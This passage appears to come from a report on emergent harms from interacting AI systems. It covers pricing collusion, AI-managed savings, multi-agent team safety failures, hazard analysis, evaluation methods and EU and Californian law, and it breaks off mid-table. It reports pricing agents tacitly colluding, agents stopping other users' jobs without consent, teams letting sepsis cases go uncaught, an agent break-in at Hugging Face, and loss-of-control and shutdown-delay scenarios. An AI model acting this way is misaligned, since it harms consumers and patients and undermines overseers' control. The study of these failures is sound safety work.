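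CME Group credits the five-second pause with the recovery. It ran the safeguard and therefore had an interest in crediting it, but the timing supports the claim. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and an exchange can stop everyone who trades a contract, which no trader can do. However, the pause covered only the futures, and many shares reached their lowest prices afterwards. The SEC later approved a trial in which exchanges pause trading in a share that moves 10% within five minutes. Berman thought this treated the symptom more than the cause.

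### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Everyone saw the flash crash. When pricing programs stop competing, customers may notice nothing except that things are expensive.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program estimates how much each price will earn over time in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and corrects its estimates as profits come in. The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. If one cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. The result also held when costs or demand differed between sellers and when the number of sellers changed.

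Suppose two shops each earn 100 a day when both charge a competitive price and 150 a day when both charge a high one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 220 that day, a gain of 70. But if the rival responds with five days of low prices, the first shop loses 50 a day, or 250 in total, so it earns more by keeping its price high.

A developer who tested one of these programs alone might wrongly conclude that it competes hard on price. Against a rival whose price never changes, the program would learn to undercut every day. The high prices appear only when the rival also reacts. In the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues, this is collusion. An off switch does nothing to prevent it, because the owners, who can order a lower price at any time, are making money from the high one.

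Language models do not need long trial and error to reach prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that they too could do so without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues described their experiment as the first of its kind. Lee and Park, in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both.

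Customers may soon use AI agents to shop for them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work in which online platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit shopping agents' biases, leaving consumers worse off even though the platforms and sellers never agreed to act together.

Most of this evidence comes from small simulated markets. In a real market, a seller's high prices may attract new competitors. The harm is overcharging, which is far from catastrophic, but it can last for years, whereas the flash crash ended the same afternoon.

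### Savings managed by AI agents

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage part of the public's savings. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Kohli based the companies' returns on real ones from 1990 to 2022 and took most other values from published measurements. For example, the largest provider of AI models serves 80.5% of clients, which was its share of chatbot use in September 2026.

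In the basic version, agents manage 5% of the market. Half of them follow a volatility rule and sell shares when prices swing too widely for the client. Three in ten follow a loss rule and halve the client's holdings after a fall of 15%. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents pushed the whole market down by more than 0.62% when they managed 1% of it, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

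The shared model is an obvious possible cause, and the agents' opinions are very alike. Kohli calculates how many independent investors would vary as much as all the agents together. The calculation uses three numbers: the share of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances (0.4), the share of the models' opinions that all providers have in common (0.48), and a measure of how concentrated the providers are (0.66).

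1 / [(1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] ≈ 2.0

Millions of clients therefore have about as much variety of opinion as two investors. Even with countless equal providers, which would reduce the 0.66 to zero, the equivalent number of investors would rise only to 3.5.

Yet market-wide selling did not increase with concentration. An agent that lowers its opinion of one company sells its shares and buys another's, so shared opinions crowd clients into the same companies but take little money out of the market. The risk rules do take money out. Every agent calculates volatility from the same prices, so many of them cut their holdings at once, and their sales move prices further. Continuous checks and immediate trades made the extra fall 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as it was under an older design that used identical opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

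The remedies that Kohli tried fit this explanation:

| Remedy | Change in the extra fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% |
| More personal advice | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' trading on busy days | −27% to −59% |
| Varying the risk rules from client to client | −52% |
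| Spreading, capping and varying together | −63% |

The tightest cap achieved its 59% by restricting trade on more than half of all days. In the combination, a looser cap took effect on only 0.7% of days, because the agents were mostly no longer selling at the same time. The combination had no measurable cost for clients. The best remedy also depends on which rule the agents use. When all agents used the volatility rule, varying the rule cut the extra fall by 65%, and slower trading cut it by 19%. When all used the loss rule, slower trading cut the extra fall by 34%, and varying the rule made no clear difference.

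Having several providers does help when one makes a mistake. When Kohli made one provider's model misread the news for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it served 10%.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In 2020, the agents would have deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedy, they would have deepened it by 2.5 points, though this figure is very uncertain. In 2008, they would have made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and began buying back before prices reached their lowest point.

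The agents in this model follow equations, and the model leaves out investors who might buy what the agents are selling. In 2010 such buyers did appear, but some minutes too late to prevent a sharp fall in Procter & Gamble's share price. The result for providers also depends on Kohli's assumption that all agents use the same risk calculations, whichever company supplies their language model. If platforms let the language model decide when to sell, changing providers might also change the rules for selling.

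Varying the rules resembles setting solar plants to switch off at different frequencies, and a small experiment suggests that it can work on language models too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine agents could finish eight jobs only if at least six of them chose option A and at least two chose option B. In some groups all nine agents received the same arbitrary number, and in others each agent received a different one. For one model, about as many agents chose A with different numbers (158 out of 216) as with shared ones (160). But with different numbers the choices were better mixed within each group, and more groups finished all their jobs (nine out of 24).

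### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that work together on one project can fail in another way. Experiments with cooperative agents are better evidence that individually safe agents can fail together than the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The OpenAI agents that broke in acted as a group, but individual agents also misbehaved.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In the first task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient.

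No agent could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, treating 27 costs (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

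A second task contradicts the idea that better models make worse teams. In this task, agents built a news recommender whose most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety than single agents, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a test of a single agent nor a test of the team on a different task predicts how a team will behave.

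Srinivasan and colleagues propose *diffusion of responsibility* as the explanation, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. An agent with one module to write may never run the complete program on real data. If it does and sees that patients are dying, it may decide that another agent's module is at fault. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can also do damage.

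To test this explanation, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tried out the whole program, noticed the harm and attempted a repair. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After adjusting for those three behaviours, the difference was 4 points. This strongly supports the explanation but does not prove it. The model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

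Many natural remedies did not work reliably. Most teams still fell short when agents talked in a group chat or reviewed each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. A written statement of the safety requirements raised it by 15, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more. The two together raised it by 32 points and were also the most reliable remedy on the news task. When teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals for consulting clients, an independent ethics lead brought them above the level of a single agent.

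A program that treats every patient catches every case but ignores the budget, so a higher score in these tests is not necessarily better. The teams chose differently from the single agent between these two conflicting goals, but an operator who had watched one agent put patients first would not expect nine copies of it to do otherwise. The remedy also fits Leveson's rule that each safety constraint needs someone with both the duty and the authority to enforce it.

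### One agent for each person

Those teams had a single employer, but many agents will meet the agents of other people who want the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the outcome when each user had a separate agent with the outcome when one agent, a *coordinator*, served everybody. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings.

In the first setting, between four and sixteen researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. The measure is the value of the finished work, as a percentage of the best possible plan:

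| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to talk | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, unable to talk | 7% | 2% |

Larger groups had more idle agents. In groups of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents did something during the night, compared with only 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times and Opus 5 agents never did. The nights with such interference usually produced more valuable work.

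In a second setting, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so each booking means moving another patient's appointment. When the facts about a patient's urgency were spread over several calls, separate agents on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded for 57% of patients and the coordinator for 93%. When all the facts came in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%. Missing information explains only part of the problem. In 80% of the cases where the facts were scattered and Opus 5 agents failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Many of these patients received an appointment on a later day because the agent avoided moving a routine visit.

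Being able to message one another did not always help the agents. Agents on Opus 5 succeeded for about 70% of patients with messaging and 81% without it. Agents without messaging could still read the clinic's shared notes and calendar.

In the other two settings, users shared a queue for software changes or a group booking, and the coordinator again did better.

Paliskara and colleagues closed much of the gap. A lead told to put the most valuable jobs first raised the performance of groups of four and eight researchers above the coordinator's, but did not always do so for groups of sixteen. In the clinic, giving every agent firmer instructions about booking patients and using what they heard raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5, compared with 84% for its coordinator. This fix was made to the individual agents, which is a fair point in favor of single-system evaluation, but someone had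 to watch the agents together to find out which instructions they needed.

The coordinator is also harder to use in practice than in a simulation. It sees every user's request, which researchers in one laboratory could accept but rival fishing companies probably would not. If it misjudges something, all its users suffer.

### Whether wiring matters more than alignment

Both studies changed who could direct or talk to whom, an arrangement that Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) call topology. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, they make the much stronger claim that topology determines whether a group of agents is safe, and that the size and alignment of the models do not.

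In their experiment, four agents in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate consider 5,760 invented loan applications. In one arrangement, the agents work in a chain, each reading the earlier opinions, and the last one decides. In the other, all four judge separately and a fifth agent decides based on their answers.

Changing only the order of the agents in the chain had a large effect. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, the group approved between 36% and 95% of the same applications, depending on the order. The range was 72% to 93% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and nearly the same for a Qwen model of similar size. Elsewhere in the paper, Bajaj and colleagues give narrower ranges, 67% to 95% for the small model and a spread of 14 points for large ones, and do not explain the difference.

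In the large models, later agents almost never disagreed with earlier ones, so the first opinion effectively decided the outcome. Having agents judge separately removed the influence of order, but the small model then approved 95% of applicants with poor credit and 100% of the rest. Approving nearly everyone looks fair to every group of applicants but is useless to a lender. The large Llama model avoided this problem, approving 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

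These results make a good case for testing a group in more than one arrangement. They do not support the claim about alignment, because Bajaj and colleagues never varied alignment. Every arrangement used models with the same training and the same instructions for each role. The results therefore show that arrangement alone can change the outcome, but not whether it matters more than alignment. Their claim about size conflicts with their own figures, since the larger models were less sensitive to order and still told good applicants from bad ones. All the models they used are also well behind the current ones.

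The two team studies suggest that results depend heavily on the model. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues gave all five models the same basic team structure, and the gap between team and single agent ranged from 1 to 59 points. In the study of a shared computing budget, agents with the same tools and the same ways to communicate interfered with other people's jobs from never to about seven times a night, depending on the model. These models differ in ability as well as alignment, so neither study isolates the effect of alignment. That would require testing models of equal ability but different safety training in the same set of arrangements.

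## Assessing a system together with its network

An experiment that separated the effect of a model's alignment from the effect of how the people, devices and rules around it are arranged would be useful, but an assessor who has to judge a product this year cannot wait for it. Either may matter, so the assessor has to examine both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also recommends this, and includes the risks that arise when several AI systems and people affect one another.

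### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each covering more of a system's surroundings than the last. *Capability* evaluations examine the AI system and its technical parts, such as training data, outputs and filters. *Human interaction* evaluations examine what happens when people use it. *Systemic impact* evaluations examine the larger system it becomes part of, which can range from a single clinic to a whole labour market.

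For misinformation, an evaluator at the first layer measures how often a model states falsehoods. At the second layer, the evaluator tests whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output. At the third, the evaluator studies effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which depend partly on institutions such as fact-checkers. Results can differ between layers. For example, a model that rarely errs might mislead more people than a less accurate one if its users stop checking its answers.

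Weidinger and colleagues wrote the framework for models that generate text, images or sound, but think it may also suit other AI systems. For a robotaxi, the first layer would cover how the car behaves at a dark junction, the second its exchanges with remote staff, and the third the fleet's effect on ambulances.

Most evaluations have addressed the first layer, capability. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported that 85.6% of the evaluations their team had collected concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to December 2023 and found the same imbalance among more than 200 evaluations.

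Newer counts use other categories, so they cannot show whether those shares have changed, but they suggest a similar pattern. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) sorted 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction with users, with some measures in several groups. Few covered a full system, and most of those concerned sustainability, for example total energy use. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on AI agents. Of these papers, 83% included technical measures, 30% included human-centred ones and only 5% followed anything over time. The most recent count, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026),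 covers 210 safety benchmarks. In 68% of them the model answers single messages in isolation, and 81% test only for known risks that their designers defined beforehand.

These counts overstate the imbalance in effort. A benchmark may take an afternoon to run and a field study months, so even a well-balanced programme would contain many more benchmarks. More seriously, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion for judging the result.

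The harm a system causes depends partly on its exposure, meaning how often it receives risky requests. Suppose two chat services use the same model, which answers 2% of risky questions dangerously. If one receives 1,000 such questions a day and the other 10,000, the first gives 20 dangerous answers and the second 200. Yu and colleagues made a more detailed calculation of this kind and found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with comparable capability scores can also behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for their users.

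Multiplying a failure rate by exposure still treats each conversation as a separate event, so it would not have revealed the robotaxi queue, in which every car's wait depended on the others. Even specialists in social impact often don't assess a system together with its network. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, but excluded evaluations of effects on society because those effects depend on how people deploy a model.

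### Hazard analysis of a home-energy agent

An assessor examining the three layers also needs to know what to look for. A *hazard analysis* is a systematic search for ways a system in its setting could lead to a loss. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis built on Leveson's control loops. Mylius (2025) describes its four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, and an invented example can illustrate them.

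Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages a household's electricity, and a million homes use it. When a storm warning arrives, the agent in each home charges the family's car at 7 kW so that the battery can supply the house if the power fails.

In the first stage, the analyst lists *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. Here they include a regional blackout and injury to someone who depends on medical equipment at home. The analyst then lists *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Examples are a home with no stored power when the grid fails and a jump in total demand that exceeds the grid's reserve.

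The second hazard appears only if the analyst draws the system's boundary around all the homes. One home that switches on 7 kW is harmless. A million that do so together add 7 GW. With a reserve of 3 GW, like the European one in the German solar case, the critical number is

3,000,000 kW / 7 kW ≈ 429,000 homes.

Each hazard can be restated as a *constraint* that rules it out. The agents must leave every home with enough stored power, and together they must not raise demand by more than the reserve can cover.

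The second stage is to draw the *control structure*, which sets out who can command what and what each controller can observe:

| Controller | Can command | Can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Its own agent | The car's battery level and the bill |
| Agent | One charger | One home's meter and the storm warning |
| Company | All its agents, through updates and instructions | Logs that arrive the next day |
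| Grid operator | Power stations and the reserve | Total demand and frequency |

The table shows the weakness before any discussion of failures. The company can command the cars but cannot see total demand, and the grid operator, which can see it, cannot command the cars.

In the third stage, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "start charging", they are:

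| The command is unsafe when | In one home | In a million homes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The car is empty when the power fails | Few homes have any backup |
| Someone gives it in the wrong conditions | It overloads the house's wiring | It adds demand when power is already short |
| It comes at the wrong time | The storm arrives before the car is full | All the cars start in the same minute |
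| It lasts too long or not long enough | The car is only half full | All the cars stop together and leave a surplus |

Someone who tested the agent in one home could find everything in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand one.

In the fourth stage, the analyst works out *causal scenarios* that explain how an unsafe command could come about even when no component breaks. For example, all the cars might start in the same minute because the warning reaches every agent at once and each agent models only its own house. An update might remove a random delay that an earlier engineer had added without recording why. Or the grid operator might notice the surge and call the company, but the only employee with authority to pause the agents is asleep.

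One obvious requirement from these scenarios is that each agent should wait a random time of up to 30 minutes before it starts charging. Demand then rises by about 0.23 GW a minute (7 GW over 30 minutes) instead of all at once, which gives operators time to bring in more power stations.

This is not a complete solution, because after half an hour all million cars are charging and the total is still 7 GW. Suppose each car needs two hours and the operator has no extra power stations, so that no more than 429,000 cars can charge at once. The whole fleet then needs at least

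1,000,000 × 2 hours / 429,000 ≈ 4 hours 40 minutes.

If the warning comes only an hour before the storm, the two constraints conflict. Somebody has to decide in advance which homes charge first, perhaps those with medical equipment. An agent with data from only one house cannot make that decision well, however capable it is.

The boundary can also be too small if it covers only one company's customers. Suppose two competing companies each have 300,000 customers. Each can show that its own fleet adds only 2.1 GW, but together the two fleets add 4.2 GW. Neither company would find the total unless its analysis included the other's customers.

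### What hazard analysts have found at AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to a company that uses a possibly untrustworthy AI agent in its own research. Other researchers had already sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for this situation. Mylius listed 18 hazards, followed one through the four stages of STPA, and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. In one scenario, staff detect a serious incident but delay the shutdown because an important project is unfinished, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. The company can stop the system but does not do so in time.

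The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the missing causes, so the result supports systematic analysis in general more than STPA in particular. The effort required seems modest. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

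*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts prompts for examining each part of a control loop that contains AI: the controller's rules, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the devices that carry out commands, and the delays between them. The prompts cover a simple control loop in operation. Barrett and colleagues say they have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, or controllers that are part human and part machine. The million homes have no single controller, and neither do most networks in which emergent harm is likely, so the prompts help less with these networks than with a simple control loop.

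In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to build an example of a typical AI company whose engineers let an agent write code, then analyzed it with STPA and two related methods. With the first related method, they read AI companies' safety frameworks as if they were plans for a machine, looked for missing parts, and found about 50 points to resolve. For example, the documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. A company may have such a person, but outsiders can't check.

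The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is for cases in which every control works but the whole still deteriorates. The analyst looks at how ordinary variations in one activity affect the next. In the example, permission exceptions accumulate over months, staff delete alarms that have never caught anything, and the rules for reviewing code stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but productivity and trust in the agent drive them all, so several safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together. This is a common response like that of the solar panels, but it takes months and happens inside one organisation.

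Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data, so they can't say whether this drift is happening anywhere. They decline to rank the hazards because they would need incident and workload records to estimate how likely each one is. They also accept that other analysts could diagram the same company differently and find different hazards. An assessor could reduce this last problem by having two teams work separately and compare their lists, though this would take roughly twice the work.

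Language models can do some of the work, as they did for Carlucci and colleagues, but this adds new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards found include a falsified system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

### Simulated populations

A hazard analyst can show that a million cars might start together, but not how likely this is or how far the effects would spread. Assessors can estimate both by simulating many copies of the system with the people and devices around them. Simulations can reveal thresholds, feedback loops and the effects of scale. Once a simulation is built, running it again with twice as many homes takes little extra work, so assessors can also use it to compare remedies, as Kohli did for savings managed by AI agents.

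The main source of error is the modeller's assumptions about behaviour. In Hirth's model, for instance, electric cars caused a far smaller peak once prices responded to demand. A careful assessor will therefore vary the doubtful assumptions one at a time and report which ones change the conclusion. Checking whether the simulation can reproduce a past event also helps.

Researchers can also use language models to simulate the people. This saves them from writing rules for every kind of customer, but the simulated people may behave too uniformly, since different models often make the same mistakes. An assessor might then see a common response that real people would not show, or miss one that arises because real people copy their neighbours and the simulated ones do not.

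### Stress tests with shocks in common

In a stress test, the assessor exposes a system to a severe event and checks whether it copes. Bank regulators do this when they ask every large bank how it would fare in the same imagined recession. The event has to hit many parts at once, as further arithmetic on the home-energy agent shows.

Suppose that on an ordinary evening each of the million cars has a 10% chance of charging at any given moment, independently of the others. On average 100,000 cars are charging. The typical deviation from that average is

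√(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300 cars.

The reserve would run out only if another 429,000 cars started, more than 1,400 times the typical deviation. An assessor could simulate ordinary evenings for the age of the universe without seeing this happen, but a storm warning that reaches all the homes can cause it in a minute.

The assessor can also work backwards by starting from the failure and looking for the smallest shock that causes it. In the robotaxi example, each car met a dark signal every two minutes and remote staff could clear ten requests a minute. If cars send a request at 5% of signals, the queue begins to form when

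number of cars × 0.5 × 0.05 > 10,

which means above 400 cars. At 10%, the limit is 200. These limits are more useful to an operator than a pass or a fail, because they show how much growth or confusion the present staff can absorb.

Calculations like this take very few resources. Tests with real controllers on a simulated grid take more, as do drills in which staff have to answer a sudden surge of requests. A drill can also show whether the person with authority to suspend the service can be reached and is willing to suspend it.

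The main source of error is the choice of shocks. Waymo, for example, relied on smaller outages. An assessor can guard against this by combining events that tend to occur together. In San Francisco, a good test would have combined a power cut to a third of the city with a rise in emergency calls. But somebody still has to think of the combination, and past shocks may be a poor guide to a new kind of product.

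### Field trials

In a field trial, people use a system in a real setting while researchers watch what happens. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output (a first-order effect) from the longer-term consequences of its use (second-order effects). For instance, a benchmark can measure how accurately a model summarises a document, but not whether the summaries improve the quality of an office's work.

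The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched its ARIA programme in 2024 to combine model testing, adversarial testing and field testing with ordinary users. Schwartz and colleagues suggest using adversarial testing to discover which failures can occur, and field testing to find out how often they occur in regular use.

Field trials can reveal behavior that nobody wrote into a simulation. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe diagnostic AI systems that hospitals restricted to an advisory role, despite earlier good results in controlled tests, because clinicians did not trust them or could not fit them into their work. A trial of home-energy agents might show that many people cancel the charging because they need the car, or that they buy a second battery because the agent has made them worry about storms.

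Such trials are expensive. Researchers have to recruit participants, protect them from harm and follow them for months, since some effects take that long to appear. Developers may have released a new model by the time the results are ready.

Scale is the main source of error. A hundred homes that all charge at 7 kW add 0.7 MW, too little for a grid operator to notice. A trial could therefore succeed in every home and still give no warning. Participants are often volunteers, who may be more patient or more interested in technology than other customers. Researchers can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it took users' approval of a sycophantic model as a good sign.

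Trials become much more useful when their results feed a simulation, which can then estimate effects at a larger scale with an observation in place of one of the modeller's guesses. If 30% of the households in the trial cancel the charging, a million homes will add about 4.9 GW instead of 7 GW, and the company can send a warning to about 612,000 customers before the added demand threatens the reserve. The cancellation rate could still differ in a real storm.

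### Whether networks are too open to predict

All these methods require the assessor to draw a boundary around the network, but real networks have no fixed boundary. Customers connect devices that the assessor has never heard of, competitors copy the product, and people change their habits because of it. An assessment can also change the network, as when a company fixes one problem with a safeguard that causes another. Waymo's confirmation checks, for example, were a precaution. A sceptic can therefore argue that an assessor who claims to have covered the network has covered only a simplified model of it, and that the model gives false confidence.

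Much of this is true. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that systemic effects are hard to assess because the surrounding systems are complex and noisy, and that the direct effects may remain unknown until after release. Carlucci and colleagues considered calculating the probability of losing control of an AI system but gave up because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate its frequency. An assessor would have even less basis for putting a precise probability on the collapse of a whole society.

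But an assessor can often find a limit without predicting the course of events. To calculate that 429,000 homes would exceed the reserve, the assessor needed only the power of a charger, the size of the reserve and the fact that all the agents respond to the same warning. It was not necessary to know when a storm would come, who the customers were or what else they had plugged in. German engineers recognised the 50.2 Hz problem from little more than the same kinds of facts. Operators can also take measures that help whatever the cause, such as random delays, spare staff and a rehearsed way to stop the whole fleet.

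Some evidence suggests that open-ended testing can also reveal unexpected behaviour. Yu and colleagues classified only two of the 210 benchmarks as searching for entirely unforeseen behaviour, but they cite work of this kind that found herding among groups of AI agents. Two benchmarks are too few to show how often such searches succeed.

The objection is much stronger for slow changes in institutions. If employers train fewer people because software does the work, the important quantities are skills, incentives and political influence, and nobody knows at what level their decline becomes irreversible. Assessors can still describe the mechanism and choose indicators, such as how many claims an office could decide by hand, but they cannot certify that the process is safe.

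An assessment of a network should therefore state the conditions under which it holds, as in an assume-guarantee contract. The assessor of the home-energy agents might approve them for up to 300,000 homes, with the present model and a random delay, provided that no other company's agents respond to the same warnings. If any of these conditions changes, the approval lapses until someone repeats the analysis. This makes the network's openness less dangerous, but only if somebody keeps checking the conditions after release. An assessment that finds no hazard is weaker evidence of safety than one that finds a hazard and removes it, because the assessor may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

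### Questions for an assessor

The mechanisms in the earlier cases suggest ten questions, which apply to far more than household electricity:

| Question | Mechanism | In the home-energy example |
|---|---|---|
| How many units react to the same signal, and what is their joint effect? | Common response | About 429,000 cars that start together exceed the reserve |
| Does the reaction strengthen the signal or weaken it? | Feedback | Charging raises a flexible price but has no effect on a storm warning |
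| Can people step in before a disturbance spreads? | Tight coupling | Demand jumps within a minute, and the company sees its logs the next day |
| What do all the units share, and at what load does it run out? | Queues and shared resources | The grid's reserve, the local transformer and the company's telephone line |
| Which parts have the same model, data or supplier? | Correlated errors | One faulty update reaches every home |
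| What can happen when this system meets others that are safe alone? | Composition | Two companies with 300,000 customers each exceed the reserve together |
| Who can see the whole, and does that person have the authority to act? | Gaps in control and diffusion of responsibility | The grid operator sees the surge but cannot pause the cars |
| If operators stop the system, who or what does its work? | Loss of alternatives | Households need a charger they can still operate by hand |
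| Who loses money or customers by being careful? | Competitive pressure | Customers may prefer a rival's agent that charges at once |
| Which changes would make the answers wrong? | Drift and outdated assumptions | More customers, a new model or a different kind of warning |

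## Responsibility, law and monitoring after release

No single company could answer all ten questions. In the home-energy example, the information is split between the sellers of the agents, the grid operator and the developer of the language model that several sellers' agents use. The developer may see only a stream of requests. A full assessment needs someone who can obtain all this information and order changes if the answers are bad. This is usually a public authority, whose powers depend partly on which harms the law covers.

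### What the law counts as systemic or catastrophic

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single event. The Act's preamble mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

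The text does not settle whether harm such as a grid overload is linked to advanced capabilities. A million chargers that start together can overload a grid whether a leading language model or a cheap timer switches them on, so a developer could argue that the danger is not specific to its model. A regulator might reply that only a leading model is good enough for a million families to trust with their electricity.

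Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source. The assessment can therefore cover emergent harm, but each developer carries out its own search and knows mainly its own model.

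The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, also uses the term "systemic risk", but instead of defining it lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections or security; and harm to public health, minors or personal wellbeing, including gender-based violence. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their design and use contribute to these risks. A ranking rule that makes millions of readers slightly more hostile could therefore count, even if no single incident occurs. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and approved researchers can request the companies' data. If a risk involves several large platforms, the European Commission has the fairly weak power to invite them to draw up a joint code of conduct.

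California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, has the narrowest definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
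- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under this law, a model that stays under control, commits no crime and does not help with weapons can contribute to a thousand deaths without posing a catastrophic risk.

Three invented harms show how the definitions differ. In the first, a storm warning makes several companies' home-energy agents charge cars simultaneously, and the resulting blackout kills 60 people. In the second, one popular model gives wrong medical advice, and 60 people die in separate cases over a year. In the third, thousands of employers stop training staff because AI does the work. A court might disagree with some of these readings:

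| Law | Blackout | Separate deaths | Lost skills |
|---|---|---|---|
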